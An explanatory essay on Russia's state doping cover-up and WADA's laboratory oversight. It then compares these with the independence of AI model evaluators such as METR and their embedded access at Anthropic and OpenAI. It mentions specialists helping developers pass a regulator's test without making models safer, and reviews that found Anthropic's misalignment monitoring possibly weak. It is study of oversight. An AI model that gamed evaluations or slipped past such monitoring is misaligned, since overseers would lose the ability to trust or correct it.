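McLaren's team found 643 positive first analyses that the laboratory had referred to the ministry between 2012 and 2015. That figure includes athletes whom the ministry chose not to protect, although people often quote it as the number of positives that Russia hid. The team found the ministry's orders for 577 of the samples, 256 of them from athletics and weightlifting. A little over half of the 577 were orders to save Russian athletes by reporting their samples as negative, which makes about 300 documented cases. When the team looked up results in ADAMS, the global database, 89% of the positives appeared there as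 negative. That check probably covered mainly saved athletes, because otherwise the 89% would be hard to reconcile with the share of saves. The true number of hidden positives is likely to be higher than the 300 or so documented, since McLaren never had full access to Russian records.

Laboratory staff told McLaren they would have lost their jobs if they had refused. He concluded that they were following orders, not running their own business. He also thought the system's designers had planned for discovery, because the ministry could always blame the laboratory and abandon it.

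### Sochi

The ministry couldn't use this method at the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, because foreign experts working in the laboratory would see the results. It therefore had to change the samples before they were analysed.

The sports ministry, the Moscow laboratory, the ministry's training centre for national teams and the FSB, Russia's security service, planned the sample swaps together. The training centre collected clean urine from selected athletes months in advance. The FSB had found a way to open and reclose the supposedly tamper-evident bottles, and it had rooms inside the laboratory building. During the Games, athletes told the training centre the numbers of their sample bottles. At night, when the foreign staff had gone, Russian staff passed those bottles out of the secure area through a hole in the wall. They replaced the urine and returned the bottles before morning, and no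 Russian tested positive. Rodchenkov gave McLaren a list of 37 protected athletes, and officials added others during the Games.

Much of this account comes from Rodchenkov, who helped run the scheme, so McLaren looked for physical evidence that didn't depend on his word.

| What the investigators examined | What they found |
| --- | --- |
| 11 B bottles from Sochi | Marks inside all 11 caps, consistent with someone forcing them open |
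| 40 A samples from Sochi | Six with more salt than a healthy person produces |
| Samples from two women ice hockey players at Sochi | Male DNA |
| 13 B bottles from Moscow | Similar marks inside 12 caps |
| 26 samples from Moscow | Three with DNA that didn't match the athlete's |

Rodchenkov had said that nobody had opened the 13th Moscow bottle, and the expert who found no marks on it didn't know which bottle Rodchenkov meant. If the marks had nothing to do with tampering, the one unmarked bottle would have been the one he named only one time in 13. That is decent evidence that the marks came from tampering, but it rests on a single bottle, and all the Sochi bottles came from samples that McLaren already suspected. The male DNA is much harder to explain innocently than the marks.

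McLaren concluded that more than 1,000 Russian athletes had taken part in the concealment or benefited from it between 2011 and 2015. He reported 695 of them to their international federations, 600 from summer sports and 95 from winter sports. Being named in his files did not prove that an athlete had doped.

### The samples WADA came to collect

In December 2014, after a German television documentary about Russian doping, WADA decided to remove the samples stored in Moscow and analyse them elsewhere. This threatened the whole system, because the laboratory had reported many doped athletes as clean that summer and still had their urine in its freezers.

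WADA wrote to Rodchenkov on 7 December, ten days before its visit, and told him to keep everything, but he had most of the older samples destroyed. An earlier WADA commission put the number destroyed at 1,417. McLaren's first report repeats that figure in one place but gives "some 8,000" in another. The usual 90-day minimum for storage made the destruction look routine, but WADA had specifically asked for these samples.

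The laboratory still had to keep the newer samples, and Rodchenkov listed 37 that another laboratory might find positive. He told Nagornykh, who said he would call in the "magicians". FSB agents visited the laboratory that night, and by morning the bottles were open. There was no time to get clean urine from the same athletes, so staff replaced the samples with other people's urine. This is why the DNA didn't match when McLaren's team had the samples analysed in London.

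### What officials charged for silence

The ministry had less control over the biological passport because experts outside Russia could see the profiles. McLaren describes how corrupt officials in Russian and international athletics slowed or distorted passport cases instead.

In 2020, a Paris court convicted Lamine Diack, president of athletics' international federation until 2015, of corruption. It found that he was part of a scheme that took about €3.45 million from Russian athletes suspected of doping in exchange for concealing or delaying their cases, so that some could compete at the London Olympics. The court also convicted the federation's former anti-doping director. The marathon runner Liliya Shobukhova paid €450,000 but was banned anyway. She then got a €300,000 refund, which left a trail that helped investigators. Rodchenkov told McLaren that he had discussed the federation's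 demands for money with Mutko in September 2012, and that Mutko had asked whether things were really so bad that he needed to pay it all.

A better test can make this kind of corruption more profitable. An athlete who expects a ban to cost €500,000 may pay nearly that much to avoid it, and a test that identifies twice as many dopers gives a corrupt official twice as many potential customers. The passport identified these athletes, which gave them a reason to pay to have their results hidden.

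### Russia's denials and the courts

The Russian government admitted failings in its anti-doping system but denied running a state doping programme, and President Vladimir Putin said none had ever existed. Russian investigators charged Rodchenkov and accused him of giving athletes drugs and destroying samples on his own initiative. But Russia dismissed Nagornykh and two other officials whom McLaren had named, which McLaren took as an implicit admission. In 2018 the sports minister wrote to WADA accepting an IOC decision based on an inquiry that had found ministry officials were involved.

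The denials are hard to reconcile with the emails and the DNA. Russia had stronger grounds for disputing how far up the scheme went. McLaren had 57 days for his first report and didn't interview anyone living in Russia, because his experience on the earlier commission suggested that witnesses there would be afraid to talk. The evidence that Mutko knew about the cover-up came largely from Rodchenkov, though some documents supported it. McLaren couldn't say whether the highest levels of the FSB or the state had approved the operation.

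Cases against individual athletes often failed. In 2017 WADA agreed to close 95 of the first 96 cases that federations had reviewed, for lack of evidence. The IOC disqualified 43 Russians from the Sochi Games, and 39 appealed. In February 2018 the Court of Arbitration for Sport cleared 28 of them. It upheld the disqualification of the other 11 but reduced their lifetime Olympic bans to the next Winter Games only. The court required evidence that each athlete had personally broken a rule, and a place on an official's list wasn't enough. It didn't declare the 28 innocent. In 2019 the court also overturned Mutko's lifetime Olympic ban, because the IOC's rules gave it no power to punish him.

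Action against Russian organisations was more successful. In 2016 the same court upheld the exclusion of Russian competitors from athletics and the suspension of Russia's Paralympic committee. McLaren's evidence suited those cases because it showed how institutions had behaved. It was weaker on what a particular skier knew, and the cover-up had removed much of the evidence that individual cases needed.

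WADA later tried to fill this gap with the Moscow laboratory's computer records, which Russia handed over in January 2019 as a condition of getting its anti-doping agency reinstated. But a whistleblower had already given WADA an earlier copy of the database. When WADA compared the two, it found that someone had deleted positive findings and planted messages that made Rodchenkov look like an extortionist. Some of the changes dated from the weeks just before the handover. Without the earlier copy, WADA would have had much more trouble telling what was missing. In 2020 the Court of Arbitration for Sport agreed that Russian authorities had manipulated the data, but it halved the four-year sanctions WADA had asked for.

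### Why outside checks missed it

WADA checks whether a laboratory's staff, methods and equipment are good enough, partly by sending it samples whose contents WADA already knows. The Moscow laboratory had capable analysts and could pass such checks.

Even if WADA had disguised a test sample as an ordinary athlete's, it might not have exposed the scheme. If the first analysis was positive, staff would have sent the sample's number to the ministry. The ministry would have found that the sample didn't belong to a promising Russian athlete and ordered a normal analysis, and WADA would have received a correct positive result. To catch the laboratory, WADA would have needed a positive sample from somebody the ministry wanted to protect.

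WADA had other warnings. In December 2012 the Russian discus thrower Darya Pishchalnikova emailed it with allegations of organised doping and offered to help. WADA passed the message on instead of investigating, and in 2013 Russia's athletics federation banned her for ten years. That July, the Mail on Sunday published allegations of corruption and cover-ups involving the Moscow laboratory. In November 2013 WADA considered suspending the laboratory over the reliability of its results, but let it keep its accreditation on condition that it improved its quality control. Three months later Rodchenkov was running the tests at Sochi, and WADA's observers praised the Games' anti-doping programme as a milestone.

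WADA has argued that it had no power to conduct its own investigations until the rules changed in 2015. That explains part of the failure, but not why WADA passed a whistleblower's email to people who might act against her.

Vitaly Stepanov, an employee of Russia's anti-doping agency, had been writing to WADA since 2010. A WADA official eventually put him and his wife Yuliya, a runner who had doped, in touch with the German journalist Hajo Seppelt. Seppelt's documentary led to the first WADA commission, and the laboratory lost its right to test because of the commission's November 2015 report. Rodchenkov left for the United States and told his story to the New York Times in May 2016. According to McLaren, the ministry kept protecting athletes from detection during the commission's investigation, until August 2015, although Nagornykh had wanted to stop because of the risk.

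### Do evaders make the best testers?

Rodchenkov's career is probably the best evidence for the idea that people who know how to evade a test are the best people to design one. In 2012 he co-wrote a paper on long-lasting metabolites that covered Oral Turinabol, the steroid East Germany had relied on. The paper helped to catch many athletes in later Olympic retests. In a memo for the FSB in January 2015, he wrote that laboratories could once find the drug for only five to seven days after use but could now find it for four to six months.

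Meanwhile Rodchenkov had designed a mixture of steroids for Russian athletes that included Oral Turinabol. The drug was dropped from the mixture after the London Games because laboratories had become better at detecting it. Rodchenkov also warned his government that a retest of the Beijing samples would be a "disaster". The IOC ordered retests of London samples in June 2016, and McLaren reports that eight Russian samples contained the drug. Rodchenkov's own research therefore exposed some of the athletes he had helped to protect.

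His expertise was real, but a tester also has to report what it finds. Suppose an expert laboratory detects 80% of dopers but hides half of those results, while an ordinary one detects 60% and reports them all. The expert laboratory then reports only 40% of dopers, fewer than the ordinary one.

Other chemists could check Rodchenkov's published method in their own laboratories without having to trust him, but outsiders couldn't check his negative results in the same way while he controlled the samples. It therefore makes sense to let a former evader design tests or look for their weaknesses, but not decide which results to report. Kreischa still has an accredited anti-doping laboratory, and the reason to trust it is the independence rules and oversight that now apply to it.

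Computer security offers a more encouraging comparison. Companies pay penetration testers to break into their systems, and some of these specialists learned the trade illegally. Kevin Mitnick went to prison for computer crimes and later ran a security consultancy. The arrangement works because the client owns the system, suffers if a criminal breaks in, and can fix a weakness once it is reported. Rodchenkov, by contrast, told the Russian ministry about weaknesses in WADA's tests, and the ministry gained as long as nobody fixed them. The equivalent in sport would be a chemist whom WADA paid to beat its tests and report back.

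Secrecy can spoil penetration testing too. A client normally asks testers to keep their findings confidential, which is sensible while the client fixes the problem, but its customers may also be at risk. In 2016 hackers took data on 57 million Uber users and drivers, and the company paid them $100,000 through a programme meant to reward people who report security flaws. The hackers signed agreements to keep quiet. A US regulator was investigating Uber over an earlier breach at the time, and a jury later convicted the company's security chief of obstructing that investigation. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, limits this kind of secrecy. It tells the software's maker first and normally publishes after 90 days if the maker hasn't fixed the flaw.

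An AI developer that pays specialists to get past its own model's safeguards is like a company that hires penetration testers, at least if it fixes the flaws they find. If the same specialists tell a developer how to pass a regulator's test without making the model safer, they are doing what Rodchenkov did for Russia's sports ministry. Both jobs require the same skills, so the regulator would need to know who else employs the specialists and what they have agreed not to tell it.

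## How does sport try to keep its laboratories independent?

WADA decides which laboratories may test athletes' samples, and laboratories must follow its rules to keep that permission. Under the rules that apply from 1 January 2027, no sports ministry may run a laboratory, and WADA regularly checks how well the chemists do their work. It has fewer ways to catch a skilled laboratory that lies about its results. Laboratories also depend heavily on WADA, which sports bodies and governments fund and help to govern.

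Most of the rules carry over from WADA's *ISL* (2021), the previous edition of the International Standard for Laboratories. The table shows the changes most relevant to independence and competence.

| | 2021 edition | 2027 edition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Government bodies that may not control a laboratory | Those responsible for sport performance | Also their subsidiaries, and bodies "related to" sport performance |
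| Minimum samples a year | 3,000 | 3,000, of which 2,500 must be urine |
| Research | At least 7% of the anti-doping budget | No fixed share, but one published paper every two years |
| Code of ethics on collusion over WADA's test samples | No specific mention | Explicit ban |
| Code of ethics on harmful conduct | Staff may not harm the anti-doping programme | Staff may not harm the programme "or WADA" |

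Before the urine minimum, a laboratory could count blood samples for the biological passport toward the 3,000, although these require a cell count rather than a search for hundreds of drugs. The research rule may have become easier to meet, since a paper written jointly with another laboratory counts.

### Ministries, money and customers

An anti-doping organisation, sports body or sports ministry may not administer a laboratory or have authority over it. WADA also requires the laboratory to control its own budget, equipment, staff, research, analysis and reporting. These rules would have barred Russia's sports ministry from controlling the Moscow laboratory. The 2021 edition of the rules gave laboratories until 1 January 2022 to comply, more than six years after the Moscow laboratory lost its right to test.

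When one organization controls both athletes' training and their drug testing, it can do harm even if nobody orders a cover-up. iNADO's *Independence of the Doping Control Process* (2026), a paper by the association of national anti-doping agencies, gives the example of the Australian Institute of Sport, which once both developed elite athletes and tested them for drugs. A parliamentary inquiry in 1989 called its testing policy "worse than no drug program at all", because doped athletes might have been able to cite the tests as proof that they were clean.

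The independence rule leaves an obvious gap, because laboratories may still take research grants and other funding from governments, sports organisations and anti-doping agencies. A new laboratory needs its host, often a university or hospital, to guarantee at least three years of support. A government that can't order a laboratory to drop a positive result may still be able to cut the host university's grant without giving a reason. But banning such funding would probably close most laboratories, since hardly anyone else wants to pay for anti-doping tests.

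Laboratories must analyse at least 3,000 samples a year to keep their analysts in practice. At the worldwide rate of 0.78%, 3,000 samples contain only about 23 positives, so a much smaller laboratory would rarely see one. But the samples must come from anti-doping organisations, or from firms that collect for them, so the minimum also makes laboratories dependent on these customers. Suppose a laboratory analyses 3,600 samples a year and its national agency supplies 2,000 of them. If the agency takes its samples elsewhere, the laboratory falls to 1,600 and WADA may suspend it. The director knows this, so the agency can influence the laboratory without threatening to leave.

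WADA can make allowances, for instance when it has declared one of a laboratory's customers non-compliant with the Code. A laboratory with many customers in different countries is much harder to pressure than one that depends on its national agency.

### How a laboratory proves its competence

A new laboratory goes through two trial stages, each lasting up to three years. In the first, as a candidate, it analyses at least ten blind samples, whose contents only WADA knows. In the second, called probation, it must successfully analyse at least 15 more over about a year. It then takes a final test of at least 15 samples and must report the results within seven days of opening them. WADA also inspects its premises.

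These tests are meant to keep out laboratories that would miss drugs or accuse innocent athletes. Thirty samples can expose a bad laboratory but can't reliably distinguish a good one from a very good one. The table shows the chance that a laboratory makes no mistakes, assuming its errors are independent.

| Share of samples it usually gets right | No mistakes in 15 | No mistakes in 30 |
| --- | --- | --- |
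| 99% | 86% | 74% |
| 95% | 46% | 21% |
| 90% | 21% | 4% |

A laboratory that got 5% of samples wrong would be dangerous in routine use, but it would still have about a one-in-five chance of getting all 30 right. WADA therefore keeps sending blind samples after accreditation. For at least its first year, a newly accredited laboratory must also get a second opinion from another laboratory before it reports a positive or atypical result. Negatives need no second opinion, so the rule protects athletes from false accusations but doesn't stop a laboratory from hiding a positive.

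The laboratory also needs accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories. An outside accreditation body, usually a national one, examines its methods, equipment and records, so WADA is not the only organization that inspects it. But an assessor who checks whether the records are complete and consistent may not notice that someone has altered them to match a false result, as staff did in Moscow.

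ISO accreditation also makes a laboratory's methods harder to challenge. Once a method is accredited, the laboratory can defend a positive result without giving any third party its validation data or its scores on WADA's blind samples. This spares laboratories from proving the same chemistry again in every case, but an accused athlete has to take much of that chemistry on trust.

### Why blind samples are a poor test of honesty

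A blind sample shows whether a laboratory can find a drug when it wants to. Even a corrupt laboratory usually wants to find the drug in WADA's samples, because a good score protects its accreditation. It knows that an ordinary blind sample comes from WADA, so it can report that result correctly and still falsify an athlete's.

WADA also uses *double-blind* samples, which look like ordinary athletes' samples. They are a better check on routine work, because the staff don't know when to take extra care. But WADA can't use them at a probationary laboratory, which isn't allowed to test athletes for anti-doping organisations and so has no ordinary samples to hide them among.

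Even a double-blind sample would not reveal a scheme like Moscow's unless the sample appeared to come from a protected athlete. Arranging that might require help from the athlete or the national agency that holds the names.

Laboratories can also collude. If several receive the same test material, one that is unsure of a result can ask another before reporting its own. The 2027 code of ethics forbids this, but two directors could confer by phone without anyone outside finding out.

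A better tool is WADA's power to have stored samples reanalysed at another laboratory, either as a quality check after the athletes' identities have been removed or with identified samples as part of an investigation. Suppose a laboratory reports 5,000 negatives a year, and 75 of them are positives it has hidden. If WADA picks samples at random and the second laboratory detects the same drugs, the chance of finding at least one hidden positive rises quickly with the number of samples retested.

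| Negatives reanalysed | Chance of finding at least one hidden positive |
| --- | --- |
| 50 | 53% |
| 100 | 78% |
| 200 | 95% |

One hidden positive test could pass for an honest mistake. To show that the laboratory had favoured certain athletes, investigators would need to find several and know whose samples they were. It also matters that inspections are a surprise, as the Moscow laboratory's use of its ten days' notice showed. WADA can inspect a laboratory unannounced, but it reserves this for exceptional circumstances.

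### Sixty days to report a new drug

A laboratory that learns of a new doping substance, method or practice must tell WADA within 60 days. WADA must notify every laboratory as soon as it knows that someone is using the drug to dope. Without such a rule, one laboratory could file away an odd peak in its test data while athletes elsewhere used the same drug undetected.

The duty conflicts with the secrecy that made the BALCO investigation work. Under the present rule, WADA would have heard about THG by mid-August 2003, shortly before the athletics world championships, and would have had to alert every laboratory as soon as it knew that athletes were taking the drug. One indiscreet chemist could then have warned the users to stop. A decade later, the same alert would have gone to the Moscow laboratory, which was helping Russian athletes hide their doping.

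I still think early sharing is the better default, because most new drugs are not part of a federal investigation. But the rule depends on laboratories disclosing what they know. Analysts can reasonably say they haven't yet worked out whether a strange signal comes from a drug, and a director who is helping athletes dope won't report the mixture.

### What the code of ethics forbids

Article 8 of the standard is a code of ethics that every employee has to sign. Besides refusing samples from athletes or their representatives, laboratory staff may not:

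- advise athletes or anyone else on masking a drug, changing how the body breaks it down or suppressing its excretion to avoid a positive test;
- give athletes or their support staff information about a test method that could help them avoid detection;
- help an athlete avoid giving a representative sample, for example by explaining how long a drug stays detectable;
- test commercial products such as supplements, except for approved research or when the authority handling a case, or a hearing panel, asks or agrees;
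- provide results or advice that someone could use to endorse a product.

These rules cover most of what BALCO bought from outside laboratories and what East German athletes got from Kreischa. They still allow some private work. A laboratory may test samples for organisations that haven't signed the Code, such as some professional leagues, provided it doesn't present the results as WADA-accredited work or let this work delay its anti-doping tests. It may also test a patient's sample if the organisation requesting the test gives a written medical reason.

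That leaves room for an intermediary. A company that hasn't signed the Code could send in samples without mentioning that its customers are athletes who want to know whether they would pass a drug test. This would break the rule against acting for athletes, but the laboratory might not realise it. BALCO told Quest that its samples were for research. Athletes can also use an ordinary medical laboratory, which WADA doesn't regulate and which may be good enough to measure testosterone or count red cells.

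Some of the restrictions protect the laboratories as well as the integrity of their tests. Accredited laboratories may not give expert testimony directly to athletes or their lawyers, though a hearing panel can still ask them for evidence. WADA also recommends that laboratories avoid analysis or testimony meant to question the scientific validity of anti-doping work. These restrictions discourage chemists from taking money to make excuses for athletes who doped, but they also keep an innocent athlete from hiring the people best able to find a mistake.

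The new ban on conduct detrimental to WADA is more worrying. The examples are fraud, embezzlement and perjury, so WADA may never use the ban against an ordinary critic. But a chemist who thinks WADA has mishandled a case could reasonably wonder whether saying so in public would put their laboratory's accreditation at risk.

Employees who suspect a breach report it to the laboratory's director, or to WADA if they suspect the director. In Moscow, only reporting to WADA would have been useful, but WADA's handling of Darya Pishchalnikova's email was unlikely to encourage anyone to do so.

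### Losing accreditation

WADA can restrict a laboratory from running particular tests, suspend it for up to six months at first, or revoke its accreditation. The grounds include loss of independence, a breach of the code of ethics and too few samples. Two unrelated false positives or three false negatives on WADA's test samples within 12 months are enough for a panel of laboratory experts to recommend a suspension or restriction. If a false positive has consequences for a real athlete, the laboratory must stop the affected tests at once.

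It makes sense to punish false positives more severely than false negatives, because a false positive can end an innocent person's career. But athletes have every reason to complain about a false positive and none to complain about a false negative, so outsiders will rarely hear of false negatives in routine work unless someone reanalyses the samples.

A laboratory can contest most recommendations before a three-person panel, and it can appeal to the Court of Arbitration for Sport if it hasn't accepted the penalty. WADA's director general appoints all three panel members, who must have no conflict of interest with either side. The panel only makes recommendations, while the chair of WADA's Executive Committee decides on suspensions and the full committee decides on revocations. The panel may also propose a private warning, so athletes and customers might never learn of the laboratory's problem.

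WADA has used these powers. In 2016 it suspended laboratories in Lisbon, Beijing, Bloemfontein, Madrid, Almaty, Rio de Janeiro and Doha, and revoked Moscow's accreditation. The Rio laboratory got its accreditation back about two weeks before the Olympics opened there. WADA suspended India's laboratory in New Delhi in August 2019 and reinstated it in December 2021.

Most of these suspensions concerned the quality of the work. In a rarer case, WADA suspended the Bucharest laboratory in 2017, and its investigators later concluded that the director and deputy director had covered up positive tests. This kind of corruption therefore did not end with Moscow.

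Suspending a laboratory also disrupts testing. WADA accredits only about 30 laboratories, and when one closes, its customers have to ship their samples abroad. Blood samples for the passport may be unusable by the time they arrive. WADA therefore has a practical reason to keep open a laboratory it has doubts about, especially just before a major event.

### Who checks WADA?

The sports bodies and governments that fund WADA hold equal numbers of seats on its board. They also fill most of the seats on the Executive Committee, alongside a president, a vice-president and a few other members who are supposed to be independent. So a sports minister who could not legally run a laboratory may help decide whether one keeps its accreditation.

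Under this shared control, governments can stop sports officials from protecting their events, and sports officials can stop governments from protecting their teams. It works less well when both sides want to avoid a scandal. WADA collects an annual fee from each laboratory, but the fee covers only part of the cost of checking the laboratory, so WADA has little financial reason to keep a bad one.

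iNADO describes how badly this system can choose its overseers. Anders Besseberg, president of the international biathlon federation, was also on WADA's board while, according to an external review, he and his allies protected Russian interests in his sport. A Norwegian court later found him guilty of corruption-related offences. In weightlifting, McLaren found in 2020 that the federation had covered up 40 positive tests and that more than $10 million was unaccounted for. No rule about laboratories could have prevented either scandal, because the corruption was in the organisations that receive the results.

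WADA began reforming its governance in 2018 and went further in 2022. iNADO welcomes the changes but warns that WADA may concentrate on technical matters, such as how an anti-doping agency plans its tests, and pay too little attention to whether the agency is independent. Outside inspections can also miss problems. A Council of Europe team inspected Russia's anti-doping system in 2013 and reported none of the problems that investigators described two years later.

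iNADO wants international federations to separate anti-doping work from the rest of their business. The 2027 Code requires this of national agencies but only encourages federations to do it, as far as their resources and structure allow. Stricter rules would give iNADO's members more influence and perhaps more customers, since some of them sell testing to federations. The scandals iNADO cites are still good evidence for its case.

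### The Chinese swimmers

The best-known recent dispute about WADA began when the accredited laboratory in Beijing correctly reported positive tests from 23 Chinese swimmers. The swimmers had given the samples at a national meet in the first days of January 2021, and the samples contained trimetazidine, a banned heart drug.

China's anti-doping agency decided that the swimmers had eaten contaminated food at their hotel, where investigators found traces of the drug in the kitchen more than two months later. The agency didn't suspend the swimmers or announce the positive tests. WADA received the decision in June and chose not to appeal. More than ten of the swimmers competed at the Tokyo Olympics that summer, and several won medals. The public found out only in April 2024, when the New York Times and the German broadcaster ARD reported the story.

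WADA replied that it had no evidence to disprove contamination. The concentrations were very low, and some swimmers had alternated between positive and negative results within a short time, which would be odd if their bodies were clearing a deliberate dose. Pandemic restrictions had kept WADA's staff from investigating in China, and outside lawyers had advised against an appeal.

Those are decent reasons to doubt that WADA would have won, but nobody has established how a prescription heart drug got into a hotel kitchen. Critics, led by USADA's chief executive, Travis Tygart, also objected to the secrecy. Athletes who prove contamination normally still have a no-fault violation on their record, lose their results from the event, and have their case made public. The Chinese agency instead found no violation, and WADA let that finding stand.

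WADA asked Eric Cottier, a former Swiss prosecutor, to review its conduct. In 2024 he concluded that it had shown no bias towards China and that its decision not to appeal was reasonable, though he criticised the Chinese agency's handling of the case. The review is somewhat credible because Cottier had access to WADA's files. But WADA chose both the reviewer and his questions, and didn't ask him to establish where the drug came from. WADA doesn't let a laboratory choose its own assessors, so it seems reasonable for critics to hold WADA to the same standard.

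The US government responded by withholding its 2024 dues of about $3.6 million, roughly 6% of WADA's budget. It also withheld its 2025 dues, and the dispute continued into 2026, with American officials demanding an independent audit. The IOC, which pays most of the sports movement's share, took WADA's side. When it awarded the 2034 Winter Games to Salt Lake City in July 2024, it reserved the right to cancel the contract if the United States failed to respect WADA's authority.

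Withholding money is one of the few ways a government can make WADA answer questions, but a government could use the same threat to protect its own athletes. The dispute could also affect laboratories that had nothing to do with it, because a new laboratory can apply for accreditation only if its country has paid its annual contribution to WADA. A new American laboratory would have to wait until the US government pays.

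## How independent are the organisations that test AI models?

No body like WADA accredits the organisations that test AI models. Developers choose their own third-party evaluators, negotiate terms with each one and can stop inviting them. METR, probably the best-known evaluator, takes no money from AI companies and has criticised one of them in print. But even an evaluator with outside funding needs the developer's permission to study an unreleased model.

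### Who pays for the tests

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluators are funded by a mix of philanthropy and payments from AI companies. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI systems, relies on philanthropy. It says it has not accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of frontier developers, the companies with the most capable models. In August 2026, METR announced in its *Updates* that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. The UK AI Security Institute is one of its donors, and METR also earns a small part of its income by advising the European AI Office.

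OpenAI offers its outside testers money or free use of its models, and says that payment never depends on the results.

A fee that doesn't depend on the result can still make an evaluator lenient. Suppose a developer pays $1 million for each yearly evaluation and has a 90% chance of renewing the contract each year. The evaluator can then expect another $9 million in later years. If a harsh report cut the chance of the next renewal to 50%, its expected future income would fall to $5 million. The harsh report would therefore cost the evaluator $4 million, even though the fee for that year's evaluation stayed the same.

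METR avoids this problem by charging nothing, though it accepts free use of developers' models. If a developer cut it off, METR could use donations to pay for that use, but it couldn't buy early access to an unreleased model.

### A desk inside the company

Until recently, most evaluators had very little access. With *black-box* access, an evaluator can only send a model requests and read the answers. *Gray-box* access adds some intermediate steps, such as the model's written reasoning, and *white-box* access includes the weights. An evaluator may also want training data, logs and internal documents. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues found that outsiders often had only black-box access, usually for a few weeks at most and sometimes for days. Developers often refused to promise that they wouldn't train on the test questions, so one evaluation could help a developer prepare for the next.

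*Embedded* evaluators work inside the company. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to having them, and on 15 October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work with access like an employee's. The team's six members have company equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. Its other evaluators, including SecureBio, a nonprofit that assesses biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and narrower rights to publish.

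METR spent part of the autumn estimating how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff a little over eleven weeks. METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. This let it learn far more than an outsider could by sending requests to a model, but the team was small for assessing a company with thousands of employees.

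OpenAI followed in mid-November with four embedded assessors: METR; Apollo Research, which tests mainly for deception; Transluce, a nonprofit that studies what happens inside models; and Goodfire, a company that sells tools for that work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) gives each assessor an agreed scope and the right to publish independently, with some exceptions.

### Who can cut or delay a report?

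The exceptions vary by arrangement. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with several developers, each company approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose. In October, METR published a review of part of Anthropic's August risk report under terms set before the embedding.

| Arrangement | What the developer can do to a report |
| --- | --- |
| METR's pilot, early 2026 | Decide which non-public information METR discloses |
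| METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report | Veto it or redact any part |
| METR staff inside Anthropic | Require narrow redactions, but not veto it |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Redact confidential information and ask for a delay |

These rights are a poor guide to how much a developer redacts. Anthropic could have blocked the whole October review but redacted nothing. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

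Much of the difference comes from what each team examined. The October reviewers worked from a single document, while the later assessment team saw data that could help a competitor build better models. Anthropic gave this as its reason for the cuts. More access therefore gives an evaluator better evidence for its conclusions, but it can also mean that readers see a smaller share of that evidence.

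METR had kept the right to say when Anthropic had redacted something and whether its findings depended on it. It also listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though it found some of the redactions hard to describe. Its main conclusion was that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but it wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR says much of the redacted evidence was open to more than one interpretation, and outside experts who might have read it differently can't see it.

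A request for a delay could do more damage than a redaction, because a warning that comes after a model's release can't affect the decision to release it. A fixed limit on delays, like the 90 days that Google's Project Zero gives software makers, would stop repeated requests from becoming a veto.

### What METR said about Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from *misalignment* (a model acting on goals its developer didn't intend) was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

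The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They described their review as relatively lightweight, since they had seen only the internal report. After Anthropic commented on the review, they made minor changes to its wording and method but kept all their conclusions.

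In a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk had been low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR (2026) also published both its original and updated reviews of an earlier Anthropic report that was due for revision, and recommended that people read the original. Publishing both lets outsiders see what changed after Anthropic had read the criticism.

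An evaluator that served developers' interests would be unlikely to have published all this. But in both autumn reviews, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was low and criticised the reasoning. That criticism harms a developer much less than a finding that it should withdraw a model, and nobody knows whether the arrangement would survive such a finding.

### Is METR too close to Anthropic?

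*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties to a client would probably have to step aside. METR told the press that it had about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models.

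Gyges points out that tokens are the main thing AI companies sell, so accepting millions of dollars' worth of them isn't so different from accepting cash. METR also received $10 million from a programme at the research organisation RAND. Coefficient Giving, whose main funders are investors in Anthropic, had funded that programme. Gyges suspects the funders expected the money to reach METR but admits having no proof.

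That chain of grants seems the weakest part of the case against METR's independence, because money that has passed through two other organisations gives Anthropic little control over METR. The tokens matter more, but the strongest objection is that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes, whereas a bank can't make a government examiner leave.

Even inspectors with legal authority can come to defer to the people they work among every day. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review how it had supervised banks. He found that its staff had deferred too much to the banks and were afraid to speak up inside their own organisation. METR could lower this risk by rotating the people it sends to Anthropic and having their drafts reviewed by colleagues who have no contact with the company.

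### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators also depend on employees willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said talking to METR was the job. In a letter, all three said they feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement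 about safety.

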